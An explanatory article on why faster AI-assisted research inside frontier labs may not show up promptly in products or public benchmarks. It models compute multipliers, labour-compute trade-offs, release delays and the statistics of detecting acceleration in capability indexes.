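# Why faster research inside AI companies may not show in products or public benchmarks

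## The steps between a faster experiment and a public score

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. The researchers who build these models now also use them to write code, run experiments and read the results. The companies say that this makes their research faster. Even if it does, their products and their scores on public tests may not improve faster, because there are many steps between an experiment and a public score, and a gain can shrink, be diverted to other uses or be delayed along the way.

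Outsiders can observe few of those steps. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a report for the Associated Press, noted that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs, and gives figures on how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Lovely (2025) had already argued, in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, that most people had stopped noticing progress because models were improving at things like graduate-level science, which few people ask chatbots about.

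### What makes a model better

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. According to Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a model's capabilities can be raised by using more compute to train larger models on more data, or by finding more efficient algorithms. A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that gives the same capability for less training compute. With a multiplier of 2, a company needs half as much compute to train an equally capable model.

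Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the two together as a product:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

If a company doubles its training compute and also finds a method that uses compute twice as efficiently, its new model will be about as strong as one trained with the old method on four times the original compute.

Researchers find compute multipliers largely by trial and error, and the trials also need chips. Experiment compute is the computation used to test ideas before and between main training runs. It competes for hardware with the main runs and with running the company's finished models for customers.

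### One idea on its way through a company

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same text if it met the material in a different order. She discusses the idea with colleagues, and perhaps with a model, and then someone writes the code to test it. Increasingly, a model writes that code, and AI's help is easiest to notice at this step. People outside the company see none of this work unless the company chooses to publish counts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does so, sorting the company's measures into inputs, process and outputs. It lists lines of code changed and research experiments as outputs, although both come early in the work of building a better model.

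Next, the researcher runs a small experiment, training one small model on text in the usual order and another on text in the new order, then comparing them. From here on, the pace depends on compute as well as people. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that researchers come up with ideas and write the code to test them, compute runs the tests, and each limits how useful the other is. If the chips are busy, the experiment waits. One AI researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* spoke of a backlog of tasks already waiting to run. Outsiders have only estimates of total computing use at this step. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes the research group's rough estimates of how much computing capacity five large developers use for research, training and inference (running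 finished models), but these totals don't reveal which experiments succeeded.

A good result on a small model doesn't show how well an idea will work on a large one, so the company runs a larger test, and outsiders don't see the test or its result. Some methods help very little at small scale and a great deal at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some parts of a model for any given piece of text. In the example, the design improves efficiency 1.1-fold for a training run of 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. Other ideas look promising on a small model but help less on a bigger one. Larger tests cost more and take longer, but a mistake in the main run would cost far more. Anthropic has a team for this, called Science of Scaling,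 and an interview with its head in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* presents its work as a way to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute.

If the idea survives, the company adds it to its training method, along with whatever else has passed since the last main run. An idea that arrives just after a run has started may have to wait for the next one. Companies guard these methods closely. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had the best access of any outsider when it studied Anthropic's internal data in 2026, but it could not publish much of what it saw. According to the notice at the head of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, and described the redactions as protecting information that could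 speed up other developers.

Then comes the main training run, which has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a vast body of text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and training strengthens whatever produced good results. Progress in pretraining is measured by loss, which shows how well the raw model compresses text; lower is better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning. Loss therefore gives the company an early measure of its progress, well before there is a product, though Kaplan adds that labs rarely share it. OpenAI published its loss trend in November 2026, and Anthropic responded with its own in December.

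Staff can start using the model while it is still internal, meaning that the public cannot use it, and sometimes while colleagues are still training later versions. The new idea can then benefit research without a release. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which a more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort yields a more capable model. None of these steps involves customers. Outsiders may hear of an internal model through an announcement, a leak or an invited review, but even invited reviewers may have limited access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

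Before release, the company usually trains the model further to make it more helpful and better behaved, and tests it for dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The frameworks also set out how test results affect the decision to deploy. Companies often publish an account of these tests, but usually only when the model comes out, so the public learns of any delay after it has ended.

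The release delay is the time between a model's general use inside the company and its public release. It can be short, or indefinite if the company keeps the model for its own use or skips it and releases a successor. Once the model is out, anyone with access can try it, and independent testers can run their benchmarks on it. The change to the order of the training text, tested long before on two small models, could not affect a public score until this point. Even then, nobody outside the company could separate its effect from those of the other changes in the same release.

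### Benchmarks and indexes

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Most are useful for only a limited time. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, random guessing earns 25%, and the newsletter Understanding AI puts the highest score a model could legitimately get at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Scores rise between those limits as models improve, but they level off near the top even if the models keep improving, and testers have to switch to a harder benchmark.

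That makes long comparisons awkward, since the models of 2023 and those of 2026 have mostly sat different exams. A capabilities index gets round the problem by combining many benchmarks into a single score. The public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. According to notes on the method under the title *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it rests on item response theory, a technique that examiners also use to compare pupils who have answered different questions. In its usual form, each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the expected score is

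1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is one half. It rises towards 1 as ability increases beyond difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. A model needs scores on only some of the benchmarks, provided that enough other models' scores link those benchmarks to the rest.

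Anthropic has an internal version called AECI, and OpenAI has one called OpenAI ECI. A company can include private benchmarks and unreleased models in its own index, so a model's AECI and ECI scores may differ. Another common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

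Public indexes mostly cover models that outsiders can use, because a tester has to run a model to score it. A company may publish scores for a model it has not released, but nobody else can repeat the test. Epoch AI's table of ECI scores has a column for how accessible each model is. In a version whose newest entries date from December 2025, the great majority of models are open to outsiders, either as a paid service or as a download. The few that Epoch marks as unreleased are older, such as Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla, both from 2022, when developers still described models in detail without offering them to anybody. Public indexes also generally date a model from its public release, so a model that staff had already used for half a year is recorded as new.

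### Four meanings of "faster"

A claim that AI has made research "three times faster" could refer to at least four quantities, which can differ widely at the same company in the same month.

Task speed-up is how much faster a task gets done with AI than without it. If a program that took ten hours to write now takes two, the task speed-up is 5. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's total useful output, as if the researcher worked that many times faster at everything. Cotra compares it to a time warp bubble in which a researcher with an uplift of 10 lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. Someone who spends half of a 40-hour week writing code, and now does that half five times faster, finishes the same work in 24 hours. If the mix of work stays the same, the researcher uplift is about 1.7, even though the task speed-up for coding is 5.

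Speed can also increase more than value because people take on new tasks once those tasks take little effort. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives the example of a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. A model can produce it many times faster than a person, but no one would have written it by hand, and research would have gone nearly as well without it. For this reason, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey on AI use at work, defining value as whatever respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

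Capability progress is the rate at which a company's best models improve, whether or not it releases them. It depends on compute as well as people, so Kwa treats a company's overall research speed as separate from researcher uplift. Acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress compared with an earlier period. A company whose best model gains the same number of index points every quarter is not accelerating, even if each gain is large. Whether a given year looks fast also depends on which earlier period it is compared with.

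The last of the four is the public rate of improvement, or how quickly scores rise among models that outsiders can test. The public can directly measure only this one.

### Where a gain could go

If researchers at a company work faster but the public rate of improvement stays the same, other inputs may have limited the gain. Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, and a good idea still needs a main training run to become a model. If compute grows no faster than before, a large increase in researcher productivity leads to a smaller increase in how fast capabilities improve. Even the company's internal index would then show only that smaller increase.

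The company may also have used the time it saved on work that never reaches a product. Staff with time to spare can try riskier experiments, most of which fail, build internal tools, or tidy up old code. Only some of this work proves useful later, and in the meantime the company's records would show much more activity but little more capability.

If the delay comes from a company not releasing a better model that its staff already use, the internal index rises while the public one stays flat. The public index should jump when the company releases that model or something built on it. If a company always held back its best model, its internal index would stay ahead of its public one.

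A fourth possibility is that the improved model is on sale but public benchmarks do not show the improvement, either because scores are already near the maximum or because the model has got better at work that no benchmark covers. Users might still notice the difference.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, each accounting for part of a lost gain. They all assume that the gain was substantial to begin with. The rival explanation is that there was little gain to lose. On this view, AI helps with a few tasks, the people who use it overrate the help, and the extra code is long-winded or barely useful, so public scores have not sped up. For a time, a company in that position would show the same trend in public scores as one with a much stronger unreleased model. Telling them apart takes evidence from earlier steps, such as timed experiments on real work or an internal index that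 includes unreleased models.

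## Why a large gain in labour becomes a smaller gain in capability

METR estimated that capability progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. In November 2026, Cotra calculated that the company's researchers would have to be working perhaps ten times faster for AI to have caused the change. She reasoned that training compute isn't growing any faster, so overall progress doubles only if compute multipliers grow about 2.5 to 3 times faster. In her estimate, finding them at that rate with the same chips takes roughly 4 to 9 times as much research labour. She adds that the company has used up the easiest ideas, which pushes the figure towards 10, though she calls that last number very uncertain.

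By the same reasoning, a company could triple what its researchers get done and still improve its models less than one and a half times as fast as before.

### From faster methods to faster progress

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so its growth is easiest to count in doublings, which can be added. Suppose that in a normal year a company doubles its training compute and finds methods that are four times as efficient. Its effective compute grows eightfold, which is three doublings, one from compute and two from methods. Doubling that pace would take six doublings a year. Compute still provides one, so methods must provide five instead of two, which means they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

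More generally, let s be the share of normal progress that comes from better methods, and let k be the number of times faster those methods now improve. The share that comes from training compute, 1 − s, carries on as before. Then

overall speed-up = (1 − s) + s·k

If methods normally supply a share s of progress, they must improve k = 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. That is 2.5 times as fast if the share is two-thirds and 3 times as fast if it is half, which matches Cotra's range.

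### From labour to faster methods

The next step needs a rule for how labour and experiment compute combine. Economists call such a rule a production function, and Cotra uses the simplest common one, Cobb-Douglas, named after the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas. It multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power that reflects its importance:

k = labour^a × (experiment compute)^(1 − a)

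Both inputs are measured against what the company would have had without AI's help. If both double, methods improve twice as fast. If the two are equally important, a is one half, and doubling labour alone multiplies the pace by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. With more labour and the same chips, researchers can choose their experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before a run starts and get more out of the results, but they cannot run twice as many experiments of the same size.

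When a is one half, the labour required is the square of k. Cotra widens her range for k to 2–3 at this point because she is unsure how large the speed-up is and how much of it AI caused. Squaring that range gives 4–9.

"Labour" here means researcher uplift, not the number of staff. Hiring more people is a poor substitute for uplift because they have to coordinate and often wait for each other's results. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much, however many people it hired. For the same reason, a researcher who supervises ten AI agents does not necessarily have an uplift of 10.

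If researcher uplift is 3 and experiment compute stays on its old path, k is √3, or about 1.73. If methods normally supply 60% of progress, the overall speed-up is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.73, or about 1.44. If the company normally gains 10 points a year on a capabilities index, and the index rises by the same number of points for every doubling of effective compute, the company would now gain a little over 14 points a year. After three months it would be about one point ahead of its old trend. An outsider comparing two releases could easily attribute that difference to noise, even if the company released every model the day it was ready.

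Small gains shrink by as large a proportion. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, guessed in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that by April AI had made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as productive, but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. His estimate also includes an earlier loss, because engineering is only part of the labour that goes into research.

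This is also why the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats a speed-up in overall progress as far more significant than an equal gain in productivity. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. With the round numbers used above, that would require a productivity uplift of about 4.7. An uplift of 1.7 would make overall progress only about 1.18 times as fast.

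### How much of progress comes from methods

If methods supply 80% of normal progress instead of 60%, tripled labour gives an overall speed-up of 1.59. If they supply all of it, the speed-up is 1.73 and the second loss disappears. The labour uplift needed to double overall progress falls from 7.1 at 60% to 5.1 at 80% and 4 at 100%.

Anthropic's recent statements suggest that algorithms account for a high share of capability gains. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, gave the same figure that day. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese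 news report, says McCandlish added that progress may keep getting faster as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs grow little.

These statements don't give a value for s, since "dominated" could mean 60% or 95%. The figure for training compute covers most of the year's models but not all. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, that the largest ones may well have used more. The s in the formula is the share before AI sped anything up. If that share was 60% and AI then doubled overall progress through better methods, methods would account for 80% of progress afterwards. So a high share in 2026 may partly result from the acceleration, and using it in the formula would make the labour requirement look too small.

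A company also cannot cleanly separate the gains from new methods from the gains from more compute, because some methods work better at larger scale. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new methods appear to be a little over three times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, they would have been only 2.5 times as efficient. Measured in doublings, the new methods alone would have produced 40% of the year's gain and the larger training run alone 48%. The other 12% required both. If the company credits all of that 12% to its researchers, their share of the gain becomes 52%.

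The link between effective compute and index scores is also loose. Faisal reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's AECI. Reinforcement learning raised the scores through a mixture of new technique and additional computation. Conversely, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, without an equivalent acceleration in measures of capability. Researchers have not agreed on why.

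### Greenblatt's exponents

Greenblatt had published a similar calculation in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The occasion was Anthropic's report of a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was then keeping from general release. His formula is

labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

The formula estimates the pace of algorithmic progress, k, rather than of AI progress overall. With four times the labour and the same experiment compute, algorithmic progress is about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt assumes that algorithms supply two-thirds of AI progress and training compute one-third, so overall progress is only about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress would take about 5.3 times the labour, compared with about 3.5 times for algorithmic progress alone.

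He chose the exponents by judgement and says that 0.7 and 0.3, in either order, are also somewhat plausible. The choice greatly affects how much faster researchers must work to double overall progress. They must work 3.7 times faster if labour has the exponent 0.7, and about 21 times faster if it has 0.3.

Other published estimates of the uplift needed to double overall progress vary just as widely. Greenblatt understood the AI Futures Project's model to require an uplift of about 8. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress through this channel would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, or about 40 if the observed figure was 4. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this estimate. Under his formula, an uplift of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast. To get Anthropic's answer with his two-thirds share, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, which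 would mean that extra labour is worth little without extra chips. He also allowed that the survey behind the fourfold figure might have captured people's impressions and not corresponded to any particular notion of uplift.

Cotra's starting range of 4 to 9 includes both Greenblatt's 5.3 and the AI Futures Project's 8. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because all three estimates come from similar models with constants that their makers chose. Lifland and colleagues also reported that even their most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project's model, made less than three months earlier, had given under a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report. They could not determine whether the mismatch came from the model's parameters or its structure.

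### Ideas get harder to find

Greenblatt's formula describes the pace at a given moment and doesn't account for researchers using up the easier improvements. Cotra's last step, from 4–9 to about 10, allows for this. Before AI contributed much, companies had to hire more people and buy more chips each year to keep up a steady pace, because each new compute multiplier took more work than the one before.

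Suppose that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last, and that a company's effort doubles every year. Its efficiency then doubles once a year. Now suppose AI doubles the company's effort once, on top of its usual growth, and adds nothing after that. Improvements come twice as fast at first, but they also become harder twice as fast. The company ends up about one doubling ahead of its old path, a lead of one year, and then returns to one doubling a year. The trend would show a step up with the same slope before and after it, and by the definition used here the acceleration would be over.

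To keep methods improving at twice the old rate, the company would need an uplift that keeps growing. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and the supply of chips grows as before, the required uplift in this example is 4 at the start, 8 after six months and 16 after a year. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* similarly holds growth in computing power constant and attributes a lasting speed-up partly to faster growth in the number and quality of researchers, who would be AIs after automation.

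How quickly ideas get harder to find is uncertain. Davidson describes a common estimate, r, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In the example above, both double each year, so r is 1. In many models of fully automated research, progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Methods that work better at scale inflate the estimate, though Davidson guesses that the effect is small given how companies probably measure their progress.

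The recent evidence from Anthropic shows no sign of a slowdown so far. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has seen no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But one year of fast progress is a short test, because in the example even a one-off gain would keep the pace above normal for months.

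### Steps that do not speed up

Cobb-Douglas has a generous feature, which is that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up part of a job has a limit. If a part that takes a fraction p of the time becomes S times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/S)

times faster. Consider a research cycle of ten days, five of them spent on thinking, coding and analysis and five on waiting for training runs. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the cycle takes five and a half days and the speed-up is 1.82. If the first half took no time at all, the cycle would still take five days, so the speed-up can never exceed 2.

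Amdahl's law applies where each piece of progress needs the same amount of every step. The earlier formula for overall progress, (1 − s) + s·k, looks similar but has no ceiling as k rises, because training compute and better methods add doublings independently.

Economists express the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function. Inputs are substitutes when it is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, meaning that a shortage of one limits what the other can do. With equal weights and an elasticity of one half, the standard formula is identical to Amdahl's law for a job in which half the work is sped up. The table gives k, the speed-up in methods, with experiment compute held fixed.

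| Researcher uplift | Elasticity 0.5 (Amdahl) | Elasticity 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10.0 | 30.3 |

For an uplift of 3, the choice of column hardly matters. If methods normally supply 60% of progress, overall progress goes between 1.3 and 1.5 times as fast in all three columns. For an uplift of 10, the choice matters a great deal. In the Amdahl column, overall progress could never go more than 1.6 times as fast, however good the AI, so a doubling would rule that column out if it came purely from AI labour, but not if it came partly from extra chips.

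The best direct evidence on the elasticity is inconclusive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fits two versions of the model to data on research compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute come out as substitutes in the first version but as complements in the second, which accounts for the need to scale up useful experiments as the largest models grow. The data cover too few companies and years to show which version is right, and they end before AI did much of the research.

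In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland describe an imaginary company with the same total compute as today's leaders but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less algorithmic progress should also expect a company with many automated researchers to make much more. That follows under Cobb-Douglas, where a tenth of the labour makes research 3.2 times slower and ten times the labour makes it 3.2 times faster. But in the Amdahl column, a tenth of the labour makes research 5.5 times slower, while ten times the labour makes it only 1.8 times faster, so the conclusion does not follow.

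Anyone who believes in the ceiling has to explain why companies would be so close to it now. Over the past decade or so, compute for experiments has grown by a far larger factor than the number of people designing them. If the two were strong complements, we might expect people to be the scarce input today and extra labour to be worth a lot. Greenblatt himself thinks something close to Cobb-Douglas holds for increases of less than about thirtyfold, and is less sure beyond that.

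### When experiment compute changes too

These figures assume that AI changes only the labour, but it can also change how much research the chips support. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, examines two obstacles to runaway progress: the limited number of experiments that a fixed stock of chips can run at once, and the months it takes to train each new generation of models. It argues that experiments and training runs could both get faster over time, because better algorithms have historically made them more efficient. If AI triples labour and also halves the compute that each experiment needs, k rises from 1.73 to 2.45, and the overall speed-up from 1.44 to 1.87. But AI agents also run on chips. If AI tripled labour but its agents took a fifth of the chips previously used for experiments, the overall speed-up would fall from 1.44 to 1.33.

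A company can also buy more chips or move them from other work, and faster researchers give it good reason to because they make each chip more valuable. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion to the uplift from AI. That expansion would greatly reduce the uplift that Cotra inferred and, by Tadepalli's estimate, bring AI's share of the company's acceleration below half. If 60% of progress comes from methods, and without allowing for ideas getting harder to find, doubling overall progress takes 7.1 times the labour when experiment compute stays on its old path. If experiment compute rises above that path by the same factor as labour, doubling progress takes 2.7 times as much of each.

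## How a release delay hides an acceleration, and for how long

Any gain that remains after these losses still reaches the public late, because outsiders can't test a model until the company releases it. A simple example illustrates roughly how much a release delay can hide. Its numbers are invented, and progress in it is smooth instead of arriving in separate releases.

Call the release delay L, in months. At time t, the public has what the company's staff had L months earlier:

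public capability at t = internal capability at (t − L)

If L stays the same, the public rate of improvement is simply the internal rate of L months ago. If L changes, the formula needs another factor:

public rate at t = internal rate at (t − L) × (1 − L′)

Here L′ is how fast the delay is growing, in months per month. If the delay grows by half a month every month, the public sees only one month of the company's progress in two calendar months, so progress appears to run at half speed. *Doppler Simulation*, part of an online book on audio processing, derives the same formula for a listener moving away from a sound source. Each part of the sound takes longer to arrive than the part before it, so the pitch drops.

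### A doubling behind a six-month delay

Suppose a company's internal models have been gaining 15 index points a year, with a release delay of six months. At month 0, the internal rate doubles to 30 points a year. The last column of the table shows what happens if the delay also grows by half a month each month from month 6.

| Month | Internal score | Public score, delay stays at six months | Public score, delay grows from month 6 |
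|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 142.5 | 142.5 |
| 6 | 165 | 150 | 150 |
| 12 | 180 | 165 | 157.5 |
| 18 | 195 | 180 | 165 |

For the first six months, public scores rise by 7.5 points, just as they would have without the acceleration, while the gap between internal and public models grows from 7.5 to 15 points. The gap doubles because the company makes twice as much progress during the same delay. Buck and Anders similarly suggest in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that a two-month head start in inside knowledge could be worth far more once research speeds up.

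Suppose a company releases its models after a six-month delay, and at month 0 its internal rate of progress doubles from 15 to 30 benchmark points a year. If the delay stays at six months, the public rate doubles at month 6. If the delay instead grows by half a month every month from month 6, the public rate stays at 15 points a year, because each month of releases covers only half a month of internal progress. By month 18 the delay is a year, and the gap between internal and public models is 30 points, equal to two years of progress at the old pace.

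A company can hide an acceleration completely only if its release delay keeps growing. If progress becomes g times as fast, the delay must grow at the rate L′ = 1 − 1/g. It must grow by half a month each month to hide a doubling, and by about nine days each month to hide the 1.44-fold speed-up that came from tripled labour in the earlier example. By month 42, a company hiding a doubling would be releasing two-year-old models, and its internal models would be 60 points ahead of its products. It would have to accept this gap while its competitors kept releasing their own models.

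The timing of the longer delay also matters. If the company starts holding models back at month 0 instead of month 6, the public first gets the old, slower progress at half speed. Public scores rise by only 7.5 points a year until month 12, so outsiders see a slowdown while research is moving twice as fast as before.

A shrinking delay has the opposite effect. If internal progress stays at 15 points a year but the company cuts its delay from six months to three over half a year, public scores rise at 22.5 points a year during that half-year. Outsiders could mistake this for an acceleration inside the company, but the faster rise can't last, because even eliminating the six-month delay would add only the 7.5 points that the company had been holding back.

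The delay could shorten or lengthen. Buck and Anders expect competition to push companies to release sooner, but less strongly if a company is confident of its lead. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes another reason for such a company to wait, which is that selling a model that speeds up research would also speed up its rivals.

Companies release models one at a time, so public capability rises in steps. Between releases, the public's best model gets a month older every month, so L′ is 1 and the public rate is zero. A company that gains 15 points a year and releases every three months adds 3.75 points with each release. If it skips a release, the public sees no change for six months and then a step of 7.5 points. That step looks large compared with the previous model, but the new score is exactly on the old trend. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written when Anthropic had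 withheld Claude Mythos from general release for four months, warns that such jumps could leave society less prepared than steady improvement would.

### Telling a new slope from noise or a single jump

Suppose the next public model scores 5 points above the old trend. The score may be a fluke, in which case later models should fall back to the old line. The company may have made a one-off gain, for example by training a much larger model than usual, and later models should then stay about 5 points above it. Or the rate of progress may have doubled, and the distance should keep growing. With releases three months apart, the three explanations predict these distances above the old trend:

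| Explanation | First model | Three months later | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| One-off jump | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Doubled slope | 5 | 8.75 | 12.5 |

The first model can't distinguish between them. The second may not be able to either, because index scores are imprecise. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4.

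We assume that each score has a typical error of 2 points, and we fit a new line to the new models, allowing for a jump as well as a new slope. Two releases then give the slope with a standard error of about 11 points a year, nearly as large as the 15-point difference we are looking for. The standard error falls to about 6 with three releases and to about 2.5 with five, which cover a year. These figures are optimistic, because we have also assumed that we know the old trend exactly and know when the break happened. The 1.44-fold acceleration would add only 6.6 points a year, so it would be hard to detect with three releases and reasonably clear with five.

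Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how little can be concluded about acceleration from one model. Anthropic tested for acceleration by fitting one line up to a chosen earlier model and another after it, then dividing the later slope by the earlier one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports a ratio of 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with the break at Opus 4.6, the next model in the series. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

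In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was a much larger model, and a company can't repeat an increase like that every few months. He proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend.

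The next release, Opus 4.7, was announced nine days after Mythos and fell almost exactly on the old line. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos owed its lead to its size. But the result couldn't rule out a later acceleration, since Mythos had little time to help with the research behind Opus 4.7. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) expects a fairly long wait between a better model's arrival and any visible effect on progress, because training takes time and researchers have to learn how to use the new tool. Any release delay adds to that wait.

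By November 2026, METR's chart covered more models, including some that Anthropic had not released. When dprkay redrew it, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fit the scores quite well. A jump alone did not, though dprkay said the whole pattern might be noise. METR itself estimated that the rate was 1.9 times the old one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses of the same data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. That range came from a year of scores and access to unreleased models, and outsiders who have only public scores have less data.

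To avoid reading too much into a chart, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight curves, from a single straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, predicted scores they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors over the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from using two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest. The reasoning models had both a one-off jump and a steeper slope. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to give much chance of detecting a break.

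Epoch AI also checked that more frequent releases were not creating the appearance of faster progress. If a company releases a model every six months, its newest public model is three months old on average. If it switches to every two months, the average age falls to one month, which shortens the delay in the formula. If scores rise 15 points a year, the best public score is then about 2.5 points higher on average, although research is no faster.

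### What a lack of visible change proves

Suppose some people believe a company's rate of progress doubled at month 0, but public scores show no change of slope afterward. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly that counts against the claim. It is the probability of seeing no change if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing no change if the claim is false. The probabilities below are assumptions, chosen to fit a delay of roughly six months.

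If progress has accelerated, the probability of seeing no change after six months is perhaps 0.8, because most of the evidence would still be inside the company. If progress has not accelerated, the probability is about 0.95 rather than 1, because noise sometimes looks like a new trend. Seeing no change is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely without an acceleration as with one (0.95/0.8), so someone who began at 50% confidence in the acceleration should drop only to 46%.

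Suppose the two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9 after eighteen months. The ratio is then 4.5, and the same person should drop to 18%. Someone who began at 80% should drop to 47%. The eighteen months include the first six, so the second ratio replaces the first and should not be multiplied by it.

A claim of hidden acceleration can therefore be tested, despite the objection that its supporters can always blame secrecy. Once they say how long the delay could plausibly be, the claim predicts a visible change by a certain time, and each further month without one makes the claim less likely.

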